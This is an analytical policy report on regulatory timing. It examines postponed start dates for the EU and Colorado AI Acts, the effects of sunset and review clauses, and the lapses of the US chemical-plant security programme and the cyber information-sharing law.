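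The Commission also missed a chance to compare the options by publishing no impact assessment. It said its amendments were technical and that there were no policy options that could "meaningfully be tested and compared". But a conditional start and a fixed start are different policies that benefit different parties, and the legislators later chose the one the Commission had not proposed.

On balance, the fixed date seems the better choice for the AI Act, though not by much. A conditional start would have applied the rules to stand-alone systems sooner only if the Commission had made its decision before 2 June 2027, and the standards bodies' record made that unlikely. It would have brought the start forward by a few months at best, while creating a year or more of uncertainty. A conditional start makes more sense when the triggering event is easy to verify and outside the industry's control,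 such as the opening of a testing laboratory, and when the notice period gives firms enough time to do the work after the trigger.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. It required firms that made or used such systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, including impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but called for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review, 2026). The law was due to start in February 2026, which gave him, the legislature and the industry about 21 months to agree on changes.

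Attempts to amend Colorado's AI Act failed in 2025, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts, and legislators moved its start date to 30 June 2026. xAI then sued to block the Act, and the federal Justice Department also went to court. The state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, said he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

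Accounts differ on whether a court had intervened by then. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Colorado rewrote the Act before any court had ruled on the suits. Both could be right if the order froze enforcement without deciding whether the Act was lawful.

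Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions. It relies mainly on notices, documentation and consumer rights, and no longer requires impact assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe "a little bit ahead of" his time.

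Unpreparedness explains less of the delay in Colorado than it does for the railways or the EU. The state postponed its AI Act mainly because politicians disagreed about its content. The delay to June 2026 did not resolve that disagreement, and it gave opponents more time to sue and lobby before any Coloradans had benefited from the law and might object to losing it. Delays elsewhere also helped opponents. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the rewrite to worries about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to displace state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act as other signs of those worries. The EU agreement came only in May, too late to have prompted the rewrite, but the Commission's proposal had been public for six months.

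### What a postponement does to the next date

A firm that expects a postponement has less reason to prepare. Suppose the home battery ban starts next year and a maker must decide whether to redesign its product now. If it redesigns and parliament then postpones the ban, spending early leaves it £1 million behind its rivals. If it waits and the ban starts on time, it loses £4 million in sales. Let *p* be the maker's estimate of the chance that the ban starts on time. Waiting costs it 4*p* on average, in millions of pounds, and redesigning costs 1 − *p*, so it should redesign if *p* is more than 1/5.

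Now suppose most of the maker's rivals are also waiting. The regulator cannot remove every battery from the shops, so it will probably be lenient, and the cost of being caught unprepared falls to £1 million. The maker should then redesign only if *p* is more than 1/2. Each firm that waits makes waiting safer for the others. After one postponement, firms may also lower their estimate of *p* for the next date, and some that would have prepared on time will wait.

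Firms that prepared early lose in each of the three cases. The five American railroads that were on schedule in 2015 had paid for a system they might not be able to use fully while other companies' trains lacked it. A European firm that hired compliance staff for August 2026 paid for them sixteen months before it needed to, while its competitors spent the money on their products. In Colorado, state law no longer requires the impact assessments that a firm had prepared, although the work may help it answer a discrimination claim. Firms that prepare early are also the most likely to support a strict date, so a legislature that disappoints them loses their support the next time somebody asks for a delay.

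A postponed date can still be credible, as every railroad met the 2020 deadline. By then the equipment was in place and the FRA could not grant more time, although Congress could have. Colorado fits the pessimistic view better, because its one postponement led to a replacement law with a later date. The EU will provide a test in December 2027. These three cases cannot show how often one postponement leads to another, especially since they were chosen because their dates moved. Some parts of the AI Act did start on time, including the duties on general-purpose models, which the companies asking for a pause had also wanted to delay.

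### When a duty cannot be met

There is a good case for postponing a duty that nobody can meet. Had Congress kept the 2015 date, the railroads would have had to stop trains or break the law. Stopping trains would have pushed many commuters onto the roads, where travel is more dangerous, and could have caused more deaths than a year's delay. The government could have kept the date and promised not to enforce it, as Colorado's attorney general did, but firms would have had to rely on an official's promise, and the public could not have known when the duty would take effect. A new date set by statute is at least public and binding.

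The argument for delay is weaker when a duty is merely expensive to meet, and the official reasons for the EU delay are mostly about expense. The Commission wrote that starting in August 2026 would risk a significant increase in costs. Of the stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The maker of a hiring tool can assess its own product, so the shortage of assessors did not prevent it from complying, and neither did the absence of a national enforcement authority. Without standards, the maker would have had to interpret the requirements itself, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. The added expense would be hardest for smaller firms to bear, but firms often have to interpret broad legal duties.

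Legislatures can also start a duty on time and delay only the penalties, as the EU did with general-purpose AI models. Makers of these models have had obligations since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. The EU kept the start date even though the code of practice meant to help them comply came out only three weeks earlier. It could have done the same for high-risk systems, requiring their makers to keep records and assess risks from August 2026 and introducing fines once the standards were ready. This approach would not have worked for the railways, because a braking system cannot stop trains until it is fully installed.

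When a legislature cannot avoid a full postponement, it can attach conditions. Railroads that wanted their deadline extended from 2018 to 2020 had to show that they had met the statutory criteria, and the FRA could reject those that had not. The EU's amendment gave makers of high-risk systems more time without requiring them to show any progress before the new dates.

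## Do sunset clauses make legislatures review their laws?

A sunset clause usually forces a legislature to vote again, but it leads to a careful review only if somebody has the staff and the duty to do it. Several American states have given that job to auditors or a standing commission, and outside Ohio their reviews end roughly one in ten of the boards and laws they examine. Parliaments have sometimes spent less than an hour deciding to renew counter-terrorism powers. No study shows convincingly that sunset clauses make government cheaper or laws better.

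### The sunset movement

English parliaments were passing temporary laws by 1500, and Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The modern movement began in 1976, when Colorado passed the first state sunset law. Most state sunset laws apply to public bodies, such as licensing boards. According to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), each body is set to expire every four to twelve years. Before that date, auditors or legislative staff interview board members, read the complaints and accounts, and recommend renewal, reform, merger or abolition.

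About 36 states adopted sunset reviews between 1976 and 1982. A survey published by Richard Kearney in 1990 found that twelve states had stopped their reviews because they cost too much, attracted heavy lobbying, closed fewer agencies than people had hoped and interested few citizens. Florida dropped its law in 2011. Texas kept its reviews, and its standing Sunset Advisory Commission reviews agencies about every twelve years. Even there, a senator who had served on the commission twice proposed abolishing it because he thought it had outlived its usefulness.

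Supporters of sunset clauses claim three benefits. An expiry date forces a review that would otherwise not happen. It lets a legislature try out a policy and decide later with better information. It also makes initial agreement easier, because opponents know they will get a second chance to stop the law.

### How often a review ends something

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, most of them between 2005 and 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards and laws they reviewed, or 21%. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104, because it reviews far more small boards and temporary committees than any other state. Without Ohio, the share falls to 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware carried out 48 reviews between them and did not end any of the boards or laws they reviewed.

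Legislatures sometimes make significant changes when they renew a board or law. In a small, admittedly unscientific sample of reports that Baugus and Bose read, seven boards or laws were renewed with significant changes, five were renewed without them, two were abolished and one decision was postponed. In 2002 Maryland reviewed the board that licensed electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current. The reviewers wanted the state to keep regulating the trade, but the trade had too few practitioners to pay for a separate board. Maryland abolished the board and gave its work to a committee under the Board of Nursing.

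Baugus and Bose think legislators mainly value sunset reviews as a bargaining tool. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, while agencies deal every day with the governor's staff and the industries they regulate. An agency that needs a vote to survive has a reason to listen to legislators. This would explain why states keep paying for reviews that lead to few closures, and it suggests that the number of closures understates the reviews' effect.

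### What the Texas savings figures count

West Virginia University's *There Goes the Sun* reports that the Texas commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and that the legislature adopted three quarters of the funding and legal changes the commission proposed. The commission expects these changes to save $135 million over five years. It estimates that it has saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it. An earlier study for the Nevada legislature, which Baugus and Bose cite, estimated savings of $27 for every dollar spent in Texas over the 27 years to 2009, and $42 in Minnesota.

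The Nevada study relied on fiscal notes, which are official estimates of what a bill will cost or save, and the commission's $135 million figure is also a forecast. These forecasts do not show that the state later saved the money, and they include savings from changes that legislators might have made without the review. If the $17 ratio counts only the money appropriated to the commission, it also leaves out the time that agencies spend evaluating themselves and legislators spend in hearings. Baugus and Bose estimate that a single review can take several thousand hours of work.

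Even at face value, $135 million over five years is less than a dollar a year for each Texan, so it is unsurprising that Jonathan Waller's 2009 doctoral thesis, which Baugus and Bose also cite, found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Baugus and Bose suggest that wasteful states may have been more likely to adopt sunset laws, which then brought their spending into line with other states. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the laws had little effect, and comparing spending levels can't show which is right.

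### Do sunset laws make states richer?

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, examines the output of the American states from 1963 to 2022. It separates laws that put expiry dates on agencies from laws that put them on regulations.

Quandt and Jones estimate that sunset laws for agencies raised output per person by 27% to 60%, or $9,000 to $14,000. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a state's output per person after it adopted a sunset law and subtracts the change over the same years in states without one. The method works only if output per person would otherwise have grown at the same pace in both groups.

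They also compared individual states with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose output closely matched that state's before it adopted the law. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Since 1991, Tennessee's regulations have expired within a year of issue unless the legislature votes to keep them.

The larger estimates are hard to believe. A 27% gain within ten years would add about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, which is more than the usual American growth rate per person. Savings of the size Texas reports could not produce a gain that large, so nearly all of it would have to come from lighter regulation of private business. The comparison is also unreliable, because so many states adopted sunset laws within about six years that few remained to compare them with. Oil prices also pushed the economies of producing and consuming states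 in opposite directions during those years.

Quandt's own summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, concedes that the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" once he excludes badly matched states, and that the gains taper off about five years after adoption. He thinks the early reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies, after which the remaining agencies learned how to pass reviews. Earlier studies found no improvement in efficiency.

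Quandt is also chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which has a position on the question and campaigns in state legislatures for what it calls liberty, transparency and accountability. He recommends compulsory renewal votes and expiry dates for regulations as well as agencies. The institute's *New Research* describes his paper as the most rigorous test so far. To his credit, he has published his data and code and reports the weak results along with the strong ones. Tennessee may well have gained something, but with only one state, the effect of the expiry rule can't be separated from everything else that changed there after 1991.

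### Do legislatures learn from temporary laws?

Expiry dates on ordinary laws have a different record from those on agencies. Bar-Siman-Tov found that the share of laws with an expiry date in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, grew from 3.49% in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of these laws expired, but his findings undercut the assumption, made in much of the theory, that legislators use temporary laws as experiments to learn from.

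*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study of nine countries and the EU for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, similarly found that expiry dates had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. A rule's supporters, including the ministry, the specialist agency and the interest groups that wanted it, organise as the expiry date approaches. They are supposed to have to prove that the rule is still needed, but officials whose job is to cut regulation have no equally strong allies.

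Wegrich and colleagues also noticed that reviews usually assessed whether a rule was achieving its purpose, and rarely what it cost the firms subject to it. They regard this as a weakness because they were judging sunset clauses as a way to deregulate. Someone who wants to know whether the home battery ban has reduced fires would start with whether the rule works, though a good review would also cover its cost.

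### Do expiry dates make laws easier to pass?

Bills with expiry dates pass more often in the United States. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, took a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009 and found that 13% of those with an expiry date became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones.

The gap could arise even if expiry dates don't help bills pass, for example if sponsors add them to bills that are likely to pass anyway. It could also understate their effect if sponsors add them to bills in trouble. To address this, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children each legislator had, assuming that it affected whether a sponsor added an expiry date but had no other influence on the bill's chances. They estimate that an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passing by 60%, which would take a bill with a 5% chance to 8%. The assumption is doubtful,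 since legislators with more children may be older and more senior, and senior legislators get more bills through.

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested how sunset clauses affect public opinion. They recruited 1,639 American adults online in 2019 and showed each of them one proposed law, either on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some versions leaned liberal (such as legal supervised injection sites), some conservative (such as harsher penalties for drug possession), and some were neutral. The law was either permanent, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

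Neither kind of expiry date raised support overall, but support for the conservative laws rose, mainly because liberals opposed them less. Conservatives did not become more supportive of the liberal laws, and Underhill and Ayres call the liberals' one-sided compromise a "sucker" effect. They warn that if legislators behave the same way, frequent use of sunset clauses would gradually make the law more conservative.

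Underhill and Ayres accept that this conclusion needs caution. The sample had too few liberals and conservatives to test each group reliably, the volunteers were not legislators, and Republicans held the White House at the time. Every version of the law also came with a promised study of its effects, and an expiry date might reassure opponents more without one.

Expiry dates can also help a bill by lowering its projected cost. In 2017 congressional Republicans set many of their tax cuts to expire, which lowered the projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. A budget watchdog predicted at the time that Congress would probably renew the cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. Bills that would displace state AI laws for a limited number of years use a time limit in the more traditional way, to reassure opponents.

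### Renewal by habit

Legislatures use sunset clauses most in emergency laws, above all those on terrorism and Covid-19. Governments push these laws through quickly and with little information, and the laws restrict some of people's rights, so a later review matters more than usual. Britain's Coronavirus Bill became law in about four days in 2020. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, examined how the reviews turned out.

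Sixteen sections of the American Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, were set to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress renewed the Act several times after very limited evaluation. In Britain, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in 2003 on whether the government should keep its power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister asking for the renewal. In 2006, thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted the movements of suspects who had not been convicted. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the powers that replaced control orders.

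Under the Coronavirus Act, MPs could vote every six months to end the temporary powers, and the first debate lasted about an hour and a half. Ministers published reports every two months, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official watchdog, complained that they contained minimal detail and did not address the effect on people's rights.

Molloy and colleagues blame the wording of the clauses for some of this. A clause typically says that a power lapses unless ministers make an order and both houses approve it, without requiring anyone to evaluate the power first. Legislators also contribute. The report cites Emily Berman's study of Congress, which found that members had often relied on incomplete or misleading information about counter-terrorism laws, partly because they had not asked for better information. The promise of a later review can also shorten the original debate,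 since members feel they can accept more claims without checking them.

Fear of blame probably encourages renewal too, because legislators who vote to end a security power will face hard questions if an attack follows, but rarely face any for renewing a useless one. Renewal isn't certain, though. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons refused to renew two powers from the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001, which let judges compel witnesses to testify and let police detain people to prevent an attack. Parliament restored both in 2013.

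A legislature may rightly decide that it still needs a power, so renewing a law is not in itself a failure. John Finn studied counter-terrorism laws in several countries and found that they very rarely expired. He argues that sunset clauses should be judged by whether they produce informed debate. Most of these examples also fail that test.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had much livelier renewal debates. It lets intelligence agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the messages go into the same database as the target's other communications, and the FBI can search it for that American without a judge's approval. Congress added the section in 2008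 with an expiry date and has renewed it several times.

Renewal has changed the law at least once. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into the statute. The FBI reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some of the fall came before the 2024 law, and critics doubt the count. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of a secret court ruling that criticised the government for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without recording these as searches. If the reports are right, Congress is deciding on renewal without reliable figures.

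Section 702 expired at midnight on 12 June 2026. The House of Representatives had voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew it until April 2029, as part of a bill that also banned a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking the bill up (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The House then defeated a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats refused to extend the section after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). According to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, 19 Republicans voted no because the extension did not require warrants.

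Collection continued after the lapse because the law lets the agencies go on until the surveillance court's yearly approval runs out. The court gave its approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data, although some lawmakers feared that a company might stop cooperating while it challenged the law in court (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Congress has in effect had a nine-month grace period, which makes the lapse much less dangerous but also removes most of the pressure to settle the dispute.

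The date now matters because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will soon take control. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to renew the section by 9 December, before the new members arrive. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the officials expected a Democratic Congress to demand stronger warrant rules. Some senior Democrats also want an early renewal, including Jim Himes, who will lead the House Intelligence Committee.

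Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter in which more than two dozen civil liberties groups objected that members would then have no separate vote on warrants. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the bill.

Expiry dates have given critics of section 702 repeated chances to demand changes that they would not have had under a permanent law. They could use these chances because the programme has opponents in both parties and several well-informed groups follow it closely. British control orders had fewer such opponents in Parliament. Section 702 nevertheless lapsed largely because of a quarrel over an appointment, and its supporters are trying to renew it without a debate on its merits. Legislators must act by the expiry date, but they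 can do so without reviewing the law.

### Expiry dates set by the president

Gersen argued that temporary laws strengthen the legislature against the executive, but that depends on the legislature deciding whether to renew them. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, that put the executive in charge of both the expiry date and the renewal.

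The order told agencies that regulate energy, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), to add expiry dates to their existing regulations by the end of September 2025. Each regulation would lapse a year later unless the agency took comments on its costs and benefits and decided to extend it, by up to five years at a time. New regulations would expire within five years. The order exempted permit systems authorised by statute. Many nuclear safety rules concern licences, so it is unclear how many of them the order covers.

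An agency must normally follow the same steps to repeal a regulation as to write one, and give reasons that a court can examine. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1983, when it rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Under the 2025 order, an agency could drop a regulation by doing nothing. An agency with too few staff to review hundreds of regulations in a year would lose some of them even if it wanted to keep them. Opponents have a strong argument that the order evades the law on repeal, and that the president cannot let rules lapse when Congress ordered an agency to make them.

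FERC responded in October 2025 with a rule that put expiry dates on selected regulations and left most of its rulebook unchanged. For nuclear power, a separate May 2025 order probably matters more, because it requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026. It at least requires the commission to write the new rules and defend them.

Tennessee also puts expiry dates on regulations, but there elected legislators decide whether to keep each one. The federal order leaves that choice to agency heads, most of whom the president appoints and some of whom he can dismiss at will. This kind of expiry date would let an administration undo work that Congress ordered under an earlier one, and it does not help Congress control the executive.

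### What expiry dates cost

The argument for expiry dates is strongest where technology changes quickly. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* (1995) reports the view that a regulation can soon become obsolete while the officials who run it and the interest groups that benefit from it still want to keep it. But expiry dates also create uncertainty, which is their most serious drawback for a safety law.

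Suppose a factory for safer home batteries costs £5 million and earns an extra £1 million a year only while unsafe ones are banned. If the ban has eight years left, the factory pays for itself. If it has three years left and a chance *q* of being renewed for another five, the maker expects to earn £(3 + 5*q*) million and should build only if *q* is above 40%. The ban therefore becomes less effective as its expiry date approaches, even if parliament eventually renews it. Critics say the repeated expiry of American tax credits for renewable energy similarly discouraged the long-term investment the credits were meant to encourage.

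A legislature can repeal a permanent law too, but only by a new vote. Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that the effects of a temporary law depend on whether people expect its renewal, so a legislature can reduce the damage to investment by deciding on renewal well before the law expires. Longer sunset periods also help, because fewer investments fall near an expiry date.

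Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. The law professor Rebecca Kysar argues that legislators can use an approaching expiry date to extract concessions from groups that would lose if the law lapsed. Baugus and Bose describe similar leverage over agencies as an advantage. Leverage over firms does less good, especially if the concession is a campaign donation. An open review with published criteria would make such deals harder but could not prevent them.

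Crowded agendas are the easiest of the three problems to manage. The Texas commission spreads its reviews over twelve years and does most of the work before the legislature meets. A national parliament could do the same with a permanent committee. Without one, an expiring law competes for time with the parliament's other business, and will probably either be renewed in a rush or lapse without anyone choosing that outcome, as America's chemical-plant security programme did in 2023.

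### Review clauses as the milder choice

A review clause avoids this uncertainty, but nothing happens if the review is late, cursory or unread. The government may also be reviewing its own actions, as British ministers did when they reported on their Covid powers.

Molloy and colleagues recommend stronger clauses that specify what the review must cover and who will do it. One option is an independent reviewer whose report goes to the legislature. A review clause also works better if the law requires officials to collect data from the start. Otherwise, a reviewer in the fifth year of the battery ban could not easily work out how many fires there were before it.

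A law can also combine sunset and review clauses, with the report due perhaps a year before the law expires. Underhill and Ayres describe a stricter version, in which a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. Drafters must then choose whether a good result renews the law automatically or only allows the legislature to renew it. Automatic renewal keeps a successful law in force even if the legislature is too divided to renew it, but it gives considerable power to whoever writes the evaluation.

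Australia applies expiry dates to its regulations rather than its Acts. Under a 2003 law, a federal regulation normally lapses after ten years unless the government remakes it, exempts it or postpones the date. An official review found the scheme effective overall, subject to some corrections. If a regulation lapses by mistake, the Act behind it remains in force and ministers can write a new regulation, so the damage is easier to repair than when an entire Act expires.

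Drafters can also put an expiry date on some parts of a law and a review clause on others. An expiry date on the whole Home Battery Safety Act could put dangerous batteries back on sale if parliament was too busy to renew it. The ban is better suited to a review clause, with data on fires, inspections and compliance costs. If the Act also let inspectors enter homes without a warrant, that power could carry an expiry date, because an accidental lapse would do less harm than keeping the power out of habit.

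## What happens when a safety or security law expires without a decision?

When a safety law expires without a decision, the regulator usually has to stop work at once, and firms choose for themselves which precautions to keep. The US Congress let a security programme for chemical plants expire in July 2023 and had still not revived it in November 2026. A law that protects companies when they share data on cyber attacks has also expired twice, and Congress revived it each time with a short extension. Both laws had wide bipartisan support, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky did the most to block a lasting renewal of each.

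### The chemical-plant programme

Congress set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) after the attacks of September 2001 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. Companies holding more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them to the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, screened more than 40,000 sites and rated about 3,200 as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering matters such as fences, staff checks and training. CISA approved the plans and inspected the sites but let the owners choose the measures.

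On 25 July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The next day Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Paul objected to what he called its "quick passage", according to Chemical Facility Security News (2023), a specialist blog. The Senate went into recess without voting, and the programme's authority ended on 28 July.

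ICIS's *Senator's opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023) reports that Paul told the Senate he would accept renewal if every future proposal before Congress carried a score showing how far it duplicated existing programmes. He also argued that the chemical rules burdened business, kept new firms out and largely repeated other agencies' work. His claim of duplication had some support from government auditors, who found in 2021 that six of eight other federal chemical programmes had requirements that overlapped with these rules for some sites. But they also found that the law's exemptions for some sites might leave gaps, so their report supported redesigning the programme more than ending it.

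CISA's *CFATS Announcement* (2023) states that the agency could no longer make companies report their chemicals, inspect them or require them to follow their own security plans. Four months later, Murray (2023), the agency's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that CISA had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of those visits. At that rate, four months without inspections meant about 640 missed visits and more than 200 undetected gaps. CISA had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist, so about 36,000 people had gained or kept access to dangerous chemicals without a check. Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired such chemicals since the law lapsed.

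HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, an article written in CISA's voice, gives slightly different figures of 180 new sites and 41,000 unchecked people. Both sets of figures are estimates based on rates from before the lapse, because companies no longer send CISA the information needed for an actual count.

Murray also argued that CISA would probably have caught somebody with suspected terrorist ties in those four months, since its checks had identified "more than 10" such people over the years. One match among 36,000 names would be expected if the agency had found those ten among no more than about 360,000 names, but she does not give the total. Her claim may be right, but it cannot be checked from her figures. She was also arguing for her own programme's return. All her numbers measure lost supervision, and none shows that a theft or an attack followed. The lapse also made it harder to find out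 whether one did, because CISA no longer has an accurate picture of where the dangerous chemicals are.

Companies could keep the fences and cameras they had already paid for. The Congressional Research Service thought they were more likely to cut running costs, such as trained staff to watch the cameras. Even companies that wanted to check new workers against the watchlist could no longer do so, because CISA had closed the online portal. CISA still offers free advice and visits under a voluntary scheme called ChemLock, but Murray called it "in no way a replacement". The sites that ask for a visit are probably the ones that already take security seriously.

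Chemical distributors wanted the programme back. Eric Byer, the chief executive of their association, told ICIS for *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) that Paul remained the main obstacle and had shown little interest in discussing the programme. It had still not returned in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. At its previous rate, CISA would have carried out about 6,400 inspections during the lapse, or two for every high-risk site.

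### The cyber-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (usually called CISA 2015, and easily confused with the agency CISA) works differently, because it protects companies and hardly regulates them. Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are using a particular website to break into its systems. Sharing the address would help other banks, but the first bank's lawyers may worry about lawsuits, competition law or a journalist obtaining the report through a public records request. The Act removes most of those risks for companies that share such data with the government or each other, provided they remove personal information first.

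Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. In July 2025 senators put a plain ten-year renewal into an intelligence bill and later tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but opponents blocked it, as Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* describes. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, the same night that government funding lapsed and a shutdown began.

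On 16 October, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked for unanimous consent to a ten-year renewal, but Paul objected (Congressional Record, 2025). Slotkin had already dismissed the five-week extension in the House's funding bill as a half measure. The bill that ended the shutdown restored the law on 12 November, after a six-week lapse.

That extension ran to 30 January 2026. The Act then lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed a spending bill that renewed it until 30 September. On 2 September he signed another stopgap that extended the Act to 11 December.

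The February renewal was retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that kept sharing information during the gaps were therefore protected after the fact, but they could not have known they would be when they took the risk.

Nobody seems to have measured how much threat data sharing stopped during the autumn lapse. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the real effect "appears to have been limited" but gives no figures. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), says some organisations paused sharing entirely until the protections returned, but he doesn't say how many. Homeland Security kept its automated sharing platform running, and a count of the data passing through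 it would give a partial measure. But the platform mostly carries data from government agencies, so the count would miss much of what companies tell each other.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that the exchange of threat data between companies and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse if the Act expired. Neither collapsed when the Act lapsed in 2025, but the lapse lasted only six weeks and most people expected Congress to restore the Act, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a permanent expiry.

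This time Paul wants limits on the agency CISA in return for a long renewal, saying its past work against disinformation threatened free speech. The Biden administration denied that the work had restricted speech and said it had ended anyway. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Trump's officials say they have cracked down on the work and that they want a renewal with no conditions. The dispute may also extend to the Act itself. Another security adviser quoted by Alger shares Paul's worries about government overreach but opposes opening the shared data to public requests or weakening the protection from lawsuits.

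By November 2026, the House had included a renewal until 2035 in its defence bill, but the Senate's version had none. A draft AI bill that two members of the House published in June would also have renewed the Act until 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. In early December, Congress was negotiating another stopgap funding bill, to run until late March. Earlier stopgap bills had extended the Act, and this one could extend it past 11 December.

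Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Paul will lose the chair of the committee that handles the Act, but he will still be able to object to unanimous consent requests.

### What stops, and what firms do next

A lapse can remove a duty, a regulator's power, a source of money or a legal protection, and firms respond differently to each.

| What lapses | Example | What remains | What firms can do |
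|---|---|---|---|
| A duty on firms | Following a chemical security plan | Equipment already installed | Keep it, or cut the running costs |
| A regulator's power | Inspections and watchlist checks | Voluntary advice | Ask for advice, but not for the checks |
| Funding | Fees for reviewing industrial chemicals | The regulator's duties and powers | Wait longer for decisions |
| Legal protection | Immunity for sharing cyber data | The freedom to share | Share at their own risk, or stop |

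*Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act would also have expired without the September stopgap. Such a loss is easy to miss because every duty stays in the statute while the money to carry it out runs short.

Firms respond fastest when they lose legal protection, because their lawyers can stop or restart information sharing in an afternoon. When a duty expires, the effects take longer to appear. A plant that has bought cameras won't remove them, but it may not replace them when they break. The loss of a regulator's power is the hardest to reverse, since trained inspectors find other jobs and the agency's records go out of date. Regulators reviving a chemical programme in 2027 would have to find out again which chemicals each site holds.

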